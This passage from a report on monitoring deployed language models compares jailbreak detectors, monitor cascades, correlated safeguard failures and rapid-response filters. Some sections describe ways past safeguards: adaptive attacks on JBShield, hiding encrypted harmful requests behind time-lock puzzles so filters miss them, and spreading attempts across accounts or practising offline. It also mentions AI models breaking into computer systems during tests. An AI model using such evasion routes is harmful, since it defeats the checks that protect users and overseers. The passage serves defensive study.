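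The researchers compared active monitoring with the self-retraining detector on the 2023 jailbreaks and on two kinds of automatically generated attack, AutoDAN and GCG. The 2023 collection contained no examples of either. The first row of the table is for a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attacks | Caught by the self-retraining detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from 2023 | 99.8% | 95.9% |
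| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The figures for active monitoring count only attacks that got a harmful answer, as do both figures for AutoDAN and GCG. Active monitoring caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts from 2023, but many of the attempts it missed had not produced a harmful answer. It is the weaker detector on familiar attacks, where it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, while the other detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. It did far better on the automated attacks. Its misses there came mainly from the step that separates the jailbreak from the request, which had trouble when part of the prompt was nonsense.

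Active monitoring can detect new methods because it examines results, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do when they check answers for forbidden content. But it can miss a jailbreak that works for only one request, and Piet and colleagues left out attacks spread over several messages. It also starts from a harmful answer, so it can't stop that answer if the service has already sent it to the user. The researchers argue that an effective jailbreak will spread and that the monitor will soon catch a later use. That is reasonable for jailbreaks that people share online, but catching a later use doesn't help if the first attacker needed only one piece of information and got it.

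The two detectors can work together. Among the jailbreaks the self-retraining detector missed, 57% had produced harmful answers, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. When the researchers used active monitoring to recheck everything the self-retraining detector had let through, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The gain was small partly because the 2023 collection had few abrupt changes. A larger benefit could come from showing the suspected new jailbreaks to analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the training data with the right labels.

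### How Persist-3 notices a new method

Active monitoring examines one prompt at a time. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, instead look for a change in a stream of attack prompts. They call an attack method used against a particular model an attack source. Their detector, Persist-3, checks whether any single known source could account for the most recent prompts:

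1. **Distance.** Record the model's activations for the new prompt before it answers, and compress them to at most 32 numbers. For each known source, calculate how far the prompt is from that source's average, allowing for how much the source's prompts usually vary.
2. **p-value.** Compare this distance with those of *n* calibration prompts, which are examples from the same source that the researchers set aside earlier. The p-value is (1 + the number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1). A small p-value means that the prompt would be unusual for that source.
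3. **Average.** Convert each p-value to −log *p*, using natural logarithms, so that more unusual prompts get higher scores. Average the scores over the last ten prompts, separately for each source.
4. **Minimum.** Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
5. **Persistence.** Raise an alarm if the lowest average reaches a threshold three times in a row.

The detector must use the minimum distance to the known sources, because prompts from one source are normally far from all the others. If it raised an alarm whenever a prompt fitted at least one source badly, it would do so almost constantly.

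These p-values, called conformal p-values, depend only on how the prompts rank by distance. If a new prompt comes from a given source, and the calibration prompts are a fair sample of that source, the new prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less, however the distances are distributed. For a known source, −log *p* averages about 1. The researchers' threshold for short streams was 2.386, which ten prompts would reach if each had a p-value of about 0.09.

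Conformal guarantees can fail when the calibration examples no longer represent new inputs. *Conf-Guard* (2026) applies conformal methods to jailbreaks spread over several messages. When it was calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, the guarantee sometimes failed, although the method otherwise performed fairly well. Persist-3 uses this kind of failure to detect new attacks, because a run of p-values that are too small for every known source suggests that the prompts come from an unknown one.

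### An example with two known sources

Suppose there are two known sources, A and B, with 99 calibration prompts each, and a new prompt arrives from B. Only one of A's calibration prompts is at least as far from A's average as the new prompt is, so the new prompt's p-value for A is (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. Forty-nine of B's calibration prompts are at least as far from B's average, so its p-value for B is (1 + 49)/100 = 0.5. The scores are −log 0.02 = 3.91 for A and −log 0.5 = 0.69 for B. After ten such prompts, the lower average score is 0.69, which is below the threshold of 2.386, so there is no alarm.

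The attacker now switches to a new method. Each new prompt has a p-value of 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, which gives scores of 3.91 and 3.00. The average against A stays the same, while the average against B rises as new prompts replace old ones among the last ten.

| New prompts among the last ten | Average against A | Average against B | Has the lower average reached 2.386? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.91 | 0.69 | No |
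| 4 | 3.91 | 1.61 | No |
| 7 | 3.91 | 2.30 | No |
| 8 | 3.91 | 2.54 | Yes |
| 9 | 3.91 | 2.77 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.91 | 3.00 | Yes, so the alarm goes off |

Persist-3 raises the alarm at the tenth prompt from the new method. Real scores vary much more from prompt to prompt, so the detector averages them and waits for three crossings.

A switch between two *known* sources can cause a false alarm. Suppose prompts from each source score 0.69 against their own source and 3.91 against the other. Halfway through a switch, both averages are 2.30, just below the threshold, and a less regular mixture could exceed it. The problem is temporary because each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts. In 10,640 tests of such switches on short streams, 507 produced an alarm after the switch, and the first alarm always came within 11 prompts.

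### How often Persist-3 succeeded

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 with 11 attack methods and four language models. They treated each method in turn as unseen and set the threshold without its prompts. In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unseen method halfway through, Persist-3 detected the switch 45.8% of the time. This figure is uncertain because there were only 11 methods (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%).

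SR-DKW, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither method raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. With a different data split and shorter streams, Persist-3 detected 41.4% of the unseen sources and raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams.

SR-DKW finds more new methods, but its long memory can cause more false alarms on long streams. In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and lengthened the known-source streams from 40 prompts to 1,000. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW, and from 0.05% to 1% for Persist-3. A service using SR-DKW would therefore have to set the threshold for the stream length it expects.

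The averages also don't show the large differences between attack methods. Persist-3 detected methods far from every known source much more often than methods close to one. The correlation between its detection rate and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98. If a new method produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no detector that uses only those p-values can distinguish them.

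The researchers then replayed recorded streams to see whether an alarm would have helped an existing filter. They did this with MTK, which reads activations, and Prompt Guard 2, which classifies prompts. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The streams contained 1,729 successful jailbreaks, counting repeats.

| Filter | Jailbreaks intercepted by the filter alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
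|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points hold only if stricter review always prevents the harm. The design of the test also made some gain likely, since sending more prompts for review can only raise the number of jailbreaks intercepted. The added work is a fairer measure. Reviewers would have had to check 13 to 19 extra prompts for each additional successful jailbreak intercepted.

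Every prompt in these streams was part of an attack. A "false alarm" in this study means that the detector mistook a known kind of attack for a new one, so the results don't include a false positive rate for harmless users. In a real service, something else would have to pick out the attack prompts first, and a filter trained on known attacks would be most likely to miss the new ones. Sending all traffic to Persist-3 wouldn't solve this, because a run of harmless prompts, such as ten questions about recipes, would probably look unlike every known attack and set off the alarm.

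Persist-3 therefore seems best suited to traffic that is already suspect, such as prompts from an account that filters have flagged several times. Monitoring each account separately would also help. When the researchers switched between known sources every five prompts, as might happen if a service mixed several attackers into one stream, 61% of the streams produced an alarm. When they switched every 40 prompts, 2.7% did. The researchers did not test an attacker who could see the detector's state and choose when to switch.

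### Other detectors that read activations

FrameShield, the detector from *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), looks for departures from harmless prompts, whereas Persist-3 looks for departures from known attacks. FrameShield separates what a prompt asks for (its goal) from how it presents the request (its framing). For example, a pupil who wants a final answer from the homework tutor could ask for it outright, or ask for a story in which a teacher reads it aloud. The goal is the same, but the framing may determine whether the tutor refuses.

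To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, the researchers trained a small network on pairs of prompts that shared one but not the other. FrameShield then compares the framing of each new prompt with that of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It flags anything beyond the 95th percentile, so it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble the reference set.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the better of two versions of FrameShield classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the language model, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector, JBShield. To test FrameShield on "unseen" material, the researchers held out categories of harmful goal, such as fraud, rather than methods of attack. The results varied widely. For one version, accuracy fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 76% to 83% on Llama-3-8B. A detector that ignores the goal should still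 work when the goal is new, but this test doesn't show whether it can recognise a new kind of framing, which is the harder question for zero-day jailbreaks.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce distinguishable activations in eight models, often from the early layers onwards. To disrupt attacks, they trained a simple classifier for each layer and skipped any layer whose classifier gave a probability above 70% that the prompt was a jailbreak. They tested this on a model whose safety training had been removed, so that its own refusals wouldn't affect the result. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as stopped, and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

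That test provides little evidence about detecting new kinds of attack. The training and test prompts were separate, but the jailbreaks in both sets came from the same collection, and most used familiar techniques such as role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis left automatically generated attacks, which the self-retraining detector mostly missed, for later work.

Attackers who know how a detector works can evade it even if it reads the model's activations. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), attacks designed with knowledge of JBShield succeeded 53.4% of the time in the most effective setting.

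### Unusual prompts from harmless users

Harmless prompts can be new too. When the online shop starts selling telescopes, for example, customers will ask its assistant about lenses and the moons of Jupiter.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how a change in harmless prompts affects the rate of false alarms. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, including MTK, which compares each prompt with 1,600 harmless and malicious examples. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in a tidy collection of harmless instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model, because these prompts differed from the ones used to set the threshold.

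Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brings the false positive rate back under control but makes some attacks harder to catch. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, with thresholds set this way, detectors could miss most attacks of a particular type even when their AUROC for that type was high. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Suppose every attack of some type scores higher than 98% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 2%. The AUROC is 0.98, but a detector allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts will catch none of these attacks.

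*SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector, trained on only 239 harmless examples, for jailbreaks that combine images and text. Its AUROC was 0.977 when the harmless test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, and 0.972 when they came from another. This is encouraging because the detector still usually ranked attacks above harmless inputs after the change, but AUROC doesn't show how many harmless inputs it would flag at a fixed threshold.

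Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference set to improve detection of one type of attack could reduce detection of others. A developer who adds examples of a new attack to the set would therefore need to retest the detector on older attacks after each update.

A detector can also flag a harmless prompt because it resembles a *known* attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), the paper that introduced MTK, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for. Another example is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Some attacks don't look unusual at all, and Jibunoh and colleagues gave the same warning about zero-days in ordinary software.

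Novelty is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and blocking people for it would mostly affect customers asking harmless questions about telescopes. It is more useful for deciding which prompts to check further. A monitor could pass unusual prompts to the checks that active monitoring uses. The first step would clear the telescope questions because their answers are harmless. A new jailbreak that had produced a harmful answer would go on to the ten test requests.

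## Whether monitoring makes up for what hardening misses

Developers can't find every flaw before release, so they hope monitoring will catch attacks on the rest. Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as an extension of testing that continues while people use the system. The oldest objection is that real attacks are so rare they get lost among false alarms.

### Rare attacks among false alarms

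Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, and that a monitor catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Ten million exchanges contain 100 attacks, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges it flags are attacks. Catching the other five attacks would barely change that percentage. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%.

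Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that search a network's logs for intrusions. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

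People also stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of staff who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. Axelsson also repeats old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If chemistry students often set off the monitor on a chatbot service, an attacker could similarly pose as one.

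The usual remedy is to check flagged exchanges again with a second, more careful monitor. Suppose it catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless exchanges. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 86 real flags and 100 false ones remain, so about 46% of the remaining flags are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, review time falls from about 840 hours to about 15.

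But this arrangement misses more attacks, because both monitors now have to flag an exchange to raise an alarm. A service could instead raise an alarm when either monitor flags an exchange, which would miss hardly any attacks but cause far more false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged, out of about 10 million | Share of flags that are real |
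|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both monitors must flag | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Either monitor can flag | 99.5 | 110,000 | 0.09% |

The last two rows assume that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same chemistry homework set off both monitors, and the second confirmed 20% of the first one's false alarms, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be real.

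In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its own models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This shows that a two-stage search can find very rare events without people reading millions of records, but it doesn't give a false negative rate, because nobody knows whether there was a fifth incident. An earlier scan had missed one of the four because it left out the relevant transcripts, a problem that a more accurate classifier would not have fixed.

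A service can also wait instead of acting on every alarm, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes. During the wait, it can count further flags from the same account. Suppose a million accounts send 100 exchanges each, and 50 of the accounts belong to attackers, who send 20 attacks each. One exchange in 100,000 is still an attack. The first monitor alone will flag at least three exchanges from practically every attacker, but from only about 150 harmless accounts. If the service investigates accounts with three or more flags, a quarter of its investigations will find an attacker.

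This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on users at random. In practice, a chemistry teacher may set off the monitor every week, and an attacker who needs only one answer won't send 20 requests.

How much false alarms matter also depends on what the service does with flagged requests. Anthropic passes Fable 5's to a weaker model, so after a false alarm the user gets a worse answer, but nobody at Anthropic has to spend time on it. A service that closes accounts or starts an investigation after every flag can tolerate far fewer false alarms.

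### When the monitor and the model fail together

Most monitors for language models are also learned models, and they have unknown flaws of their own. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report. Outside reviewers may also miss such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the company's internal report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only that report to work from. They were also assessing misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, rather than attacks by outsiders.

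A flawed monitor is still useful if it catches attacks that the model doesn't resist. The chance that an attack gets past both is:

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

Suppose that 1% of attacks get past the model's safety training. If the monitor misses 1% of those, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. If attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor, the monitor might miss 20% of them, and one attack in 500 succeeds. That success rate is 20 times higher, even though the monitor may still miss only 1% of attacks overall. It is still a fifth of the rate without a monitor.

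Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same chance in terms of each layer's overall miss rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their failures:

P(passes both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When ρ is 0, the layers fail independently, and the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates, p₁p₂. If both miss rates are 1%, that chance is 1 in 10,000, but a correlation of only 0.19 raises it to 1 in 500. Layers that rarely fail are especially sensitive to correlation because p₁p₂ is tiny.

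*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of defense but nobody works out how much each layer helps. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for monitors that check an agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that a monitor should block. One monitor was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

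| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Predicted to get past both, if failures are independent | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

About half of the actions that one judge missed also got past the other, probably partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the correlation between the judges, depending on the method. Using a judge from a different company brought no clear advantage.

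A monitor's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added when used with others. Yang added patterns to the pattern monitor, which cut its misses by about a fifth. But when the monitor ran alongside three judges, the new patterns caught nothing that the others had missed.

Patterns and judges are nearly independent, which is encouraging, but no attacker adapted to the monitors in this test. Someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the pattern monitor missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set its patterns did not target.

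Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models and used adaptive attackers against each safeguard separately. When they ran the same attack twice on the main model without safeguards, both runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers were easier to obtain than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

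The assembled system also did worse than the separate measurements predicted. It let through more attacks than predicted in every comparison precise enough to show a difference, and it refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60%. The models were old and weak, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. But they suggest that developers should test the assembled system instead of multiplying the results for each part.

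Layers are more likely to fail together when they were trained on the same examples, depend on the same model or examine the same text. An attacker who can test the whole system increases this risk by searching for an input that gets past every layer. It helps to combine different kinds of layers, such as a classifier that reads the conversation and a rule about which card may receive a refund.

Some studies have found less overlap in what defences miss. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) compared three defences, and each caught some attacks that the other two missed. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that two different types of classifier shared only 23% of their errors. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. If each had independently been wrong on 5% of prompts, they would have shared at most about 5% of their errors.

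### Whether a weak filter can guard a strong model

A monitor has to be cheap enough to check every exchange, so it is usually much smaller than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter of this kind can't protect every possible model. Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, someone could build a language model and a source of hostile prompts such that:

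- the hostile prompts make the model give harmful answers, and take about as long to generate as the innocent ones
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. In one design, the solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n. If the starting number is 2 and n is 33, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The answer is the last of these, 16, which is the remainder when 2 to the power 1,024 is divided by 33.

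Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Dividing 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is so large that only the puzzle's maker knows its factors. Everybody else has to do all the squarings, one after another.

In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

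The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model and can't examine the model's internals. Most importantly, it shows only that some model can defeat such filters. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, which ordinary language models don't do.

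Ball and colleagues accept that the model may seem contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in smart contracts, programs that control digital money, on the Ethereum network. The flaw seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Something milder than their construction already happens with language models. For example, jailbreakers got Claude to answer in a disguised form that looked harmless on its own.

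The theorem does not rule out several defences. A filter as capable as the model could solve the same puzzles, but it would need about as much compute as the model. Ball and colleagues also ask who would make sure the filter was safe. An activation probe is small, but it can use the results of the model's own computation. If the model has decrypted a harmful request, the probe may be able to detect that, but this is not guaranteed.

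A developer can also filter the answers. In the prompt construction, the model answers in plain text, so an output filter could recognise the answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem on the limits of output filters, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise in the answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. A refund to the wrong card is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that enforces the shop's refund rule.

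Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is well supported if it means that no such filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. It is a good reason not to rely on a prompt filter alone, especially with a model from an untrustworthy source, but it gives no estimate of how many attacks a filter will miss on an honest developer's model.

### Catching attackers while they practise

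Monitoring also has advantages over hardening before release. A developer can retrain a small classifier without retraining the model, and so respond to a new attack sooner, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology classifier. Attackers also usually have to experiment before they have a working exploit, so a monitor may detect them before they succeed.

A monitor that has a 1% chance of flagging each attempt will almost certainly flag an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, because the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. Attackers may well need that many attempts, given that red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's newest classifiers for every serious flaw they found.

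However, a single flag isn't enough to identify an attacker. If the monitor's false positive rate is 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. The attacker averages ten flags and the harmless user one, so the service could investigate accounts with at least five. It would catch about 97% of such attackers, but it would also investigate about one in 270 of the harmless users who send that many messages.

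An attacker can avoid that threshold by spreading attempts across more accounts. With ten attempts from each of 100 accounts, the attacker still causes about ten flags, but it is extremely unlikely that any account reaches five. If the service closed every account after one flag, the attacker would lose about ten and could continue with the other 90. To catch this attacker, the service has to link the accounts, for example through payment details or similar wording.

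Practising outside the monitored service helps the attacker even more. Someone who develops an exploit on a downloaded model may need only 20 attempts on the monitored service to adapt it, and there is an 82% chance that the monitor misses all of them. Exploits developed on one model don't always work on another, so this method doesn't always get past the monitor.

The attempts may not be independent either, because an attacker usually tries many versions of one idea. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect the idea in any form, the attacker has at least a 10% chance of going unseen, however many attempts they make. The 0.00004 figure is therefore best read as what a service could achieve against an attacker who uses one account and has nowhere else to practise.

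### Delay, computing and refusals

Checking each answer before the user receives it makes the user wait, but a later check can't take the answer back. A method that waits for several flags lets some of the attacker's requests through before it acts, so it can work against an attacker who needs a hundred answers but not against one who needs a single answer.

The computation that monitoring needs is now a weaker objection, since Anthropic's cascade with a probe adds only about 1% to the model's own computation. But a cascade saves computation by checking most exchanges less thoroughly, so an attack that the first stage can't distinguish from ordinary use may never reach the more thorough stage.

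Refusals of harmless requests are harder to eliminate. The latest version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were an attack, that would be about 50 refusals for every attack. Refusals also fall unevenly across users, so a biologist may encounter them every week while someone planning a holiday may never encounter one.

### Privacy and the records that monitoring needs

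A service has to keep requests to notice a pattern across many of them. Many companies that handle confidential material had arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analyses each request and then discards it. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping these customers' data for 30 days, effective 9 June 2026. The policy for consumer accounts did not change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

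Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen passwords are difficult to detect without comparing activity over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the company's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A monitor that examined one request at a time might have found nothing wrong.

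*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers in regulated industries objected to the requirement and that Anthropic dropped it in September. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar purpose, in August.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's, analyse a rolling window of recent activity and send any warnings to the customer. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays for the storage.

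This improves privacy while keeping the ability to detect patterns over time. It also moves the false alarms to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the customer's own security staff now have to deal with the alerts. A bank probably has people who can do this, but a smaller firm may not.

The design may also weaken the argument that developers can quickly retrain a monitor. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not use this data to train models or classifiers. If someone tries a new jailbreak through a bank's account, the warning goes to the bank, and Anthropic may not learn how the jailbreak works unless the bank reports it. The arrangement also works better when an attacker has stolen the customer's password than when the attacker is the person who receives the warning.

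### Models that their developers can't watch

Monitoring doesn't help the developer of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The copy runs on that person's computer and sends nothing back, so the developer can't count attempted attacks or close the attacker's account.

The remaining option is to build protection into the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material. Adding circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, made these models more resistant to attackers who supplied harmful examples in the prompt or manipulated the activations. It helped only slightly, if at all, against attackers who tampered with the model itself, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

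## From discovery to repair

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repair every copy at once, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do. The harm caused by a flaw in a hosted model depends largely on how quickly someone notices it and how long the repair takes.

### The window of exposure

The window of exposure is the time from when someone could first exploit a flaw until the fix is in use. Suppose the online shop connects its assistant to customer records, and a certain style of product review can make the assistant recite a customer's address.

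| Stage | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw appears | The shop connects the assistant to its records | 1 March |
| Discovery | A customer sees a stranger's address in a reply about coats | 20 March |
| Report | The customer tells the shop | 22 March |
| Triage | Staff reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is | 25 March |
| Containment | Staff disconnect the assistant from the records | 26 March |
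| Fix | Engineers finish a version that can read only the current customer's record | 9 April |
| Rollout | The new version replaces the old one | 12 April |

The window lasts 42 days. The flaw is a zero-day vulnerability for the shop during the first 21 days and a known unpatched vulnerability during the last 21. Attackers can use it for only 25 days because containment stops them on 26 March. Containment also prevents customers from asking the assistant about their orders until the fix arrives.

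Monitoring mainly shortens the time before discovery. If a monitor had flagged the first reply that contained a stranger's address, the shop might have started triage two weeks earlier. Logs can also show whether anybody else has used the flaw. But monitoring does little to help engineers fix the flaw faster, and the stages after discovery can be more dangerous. In Bilge and Dumitras's study of ordinary software, attacks multiplied after a flaw became public, so a slow rollout of the fix could expose more people than a slow discovery.

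Triage is necessary because some reports are wrong or exaggerated, and the finder and the developer may disagree about which ones. The week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for instance, a hacker announced a jailbreak of the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### Why a repaired model is still vulnerable

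The shop's fix is a change to ordinary code that stops the assistant from reading the record, so no wording of the review can make the assistant recite it. If the flaw is instead in what a model will write, the developer usually has to train a filter to recognise the exploit or train the model to resist it. Both methods rely on examples of the attack, so they may block the exploit without removing the underlying weakness.

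In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the researcher Jasmine Cui compares this kind of training to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do and points out that no list is exhaustive. The findings of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* fit that description. The two models blocked nearly all attacks that used fixed, familiar disguises, and most of the successful attacks came from methods that adapted to the model's replies.

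Developers can also repair more than the reported exploit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes flaws found by testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic patched prompt injections that got past early classifiers. After the testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, the company restructured its safeguards, because patching that one exploit would have left similar disguises available.

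Retraining a model can also create new flaws, because every answer depends on the same weights and a change that corrects one behaviour may alter others. The evidence for this in practice is indirect. Kang and colleagues found that image classifiers trained very hard against one distortion became weaker against the rest. The red-team study of Anthropic's models found that a minor update reduced robustness, but the update may have changed many things, and there is no evidence that a security repair was the cause. Still, a developer has good reason to rerun old attacks after every repair.

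Adding a filter avoids this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights, but a filter built quickly tends to block too much. Fable 5's first biology classifier was deliberately broad, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind it and consulting experts before the classifier could let more harmless questions through.

### Adapting a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, suggested that developers should expect new jailbreaks and concentrate on blocking each kind soon after it appears. Their best method has four steps:

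1. The developer observes one successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how it works and writes about 1,000 imitations, each aimed at some other harmful request. The researchers call this jailbreak proliferation.
3. The developer trains an input filter on the imitations together with harmless queries.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless queries at about their earlier rate.

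The researchers tested this method with six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After the filter had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of those kinds fell by an average of 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions that the filter had not seen fell by 93.6%. An attacker whose altered method used to work half the time would then succeed about 3% of the time, needing about 31 attempts for each success instead of two.

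Without the imitations, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the filter had the full set. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. These patterns worked well against the same kinds of jailbreak but lost much more of their effect against the altered versions.

These results assume that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. The researchers also chose the altered versions themselves, so nobody studied the updated filter to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks around it. They add that rapid response suits threats in which each failure does little harm.

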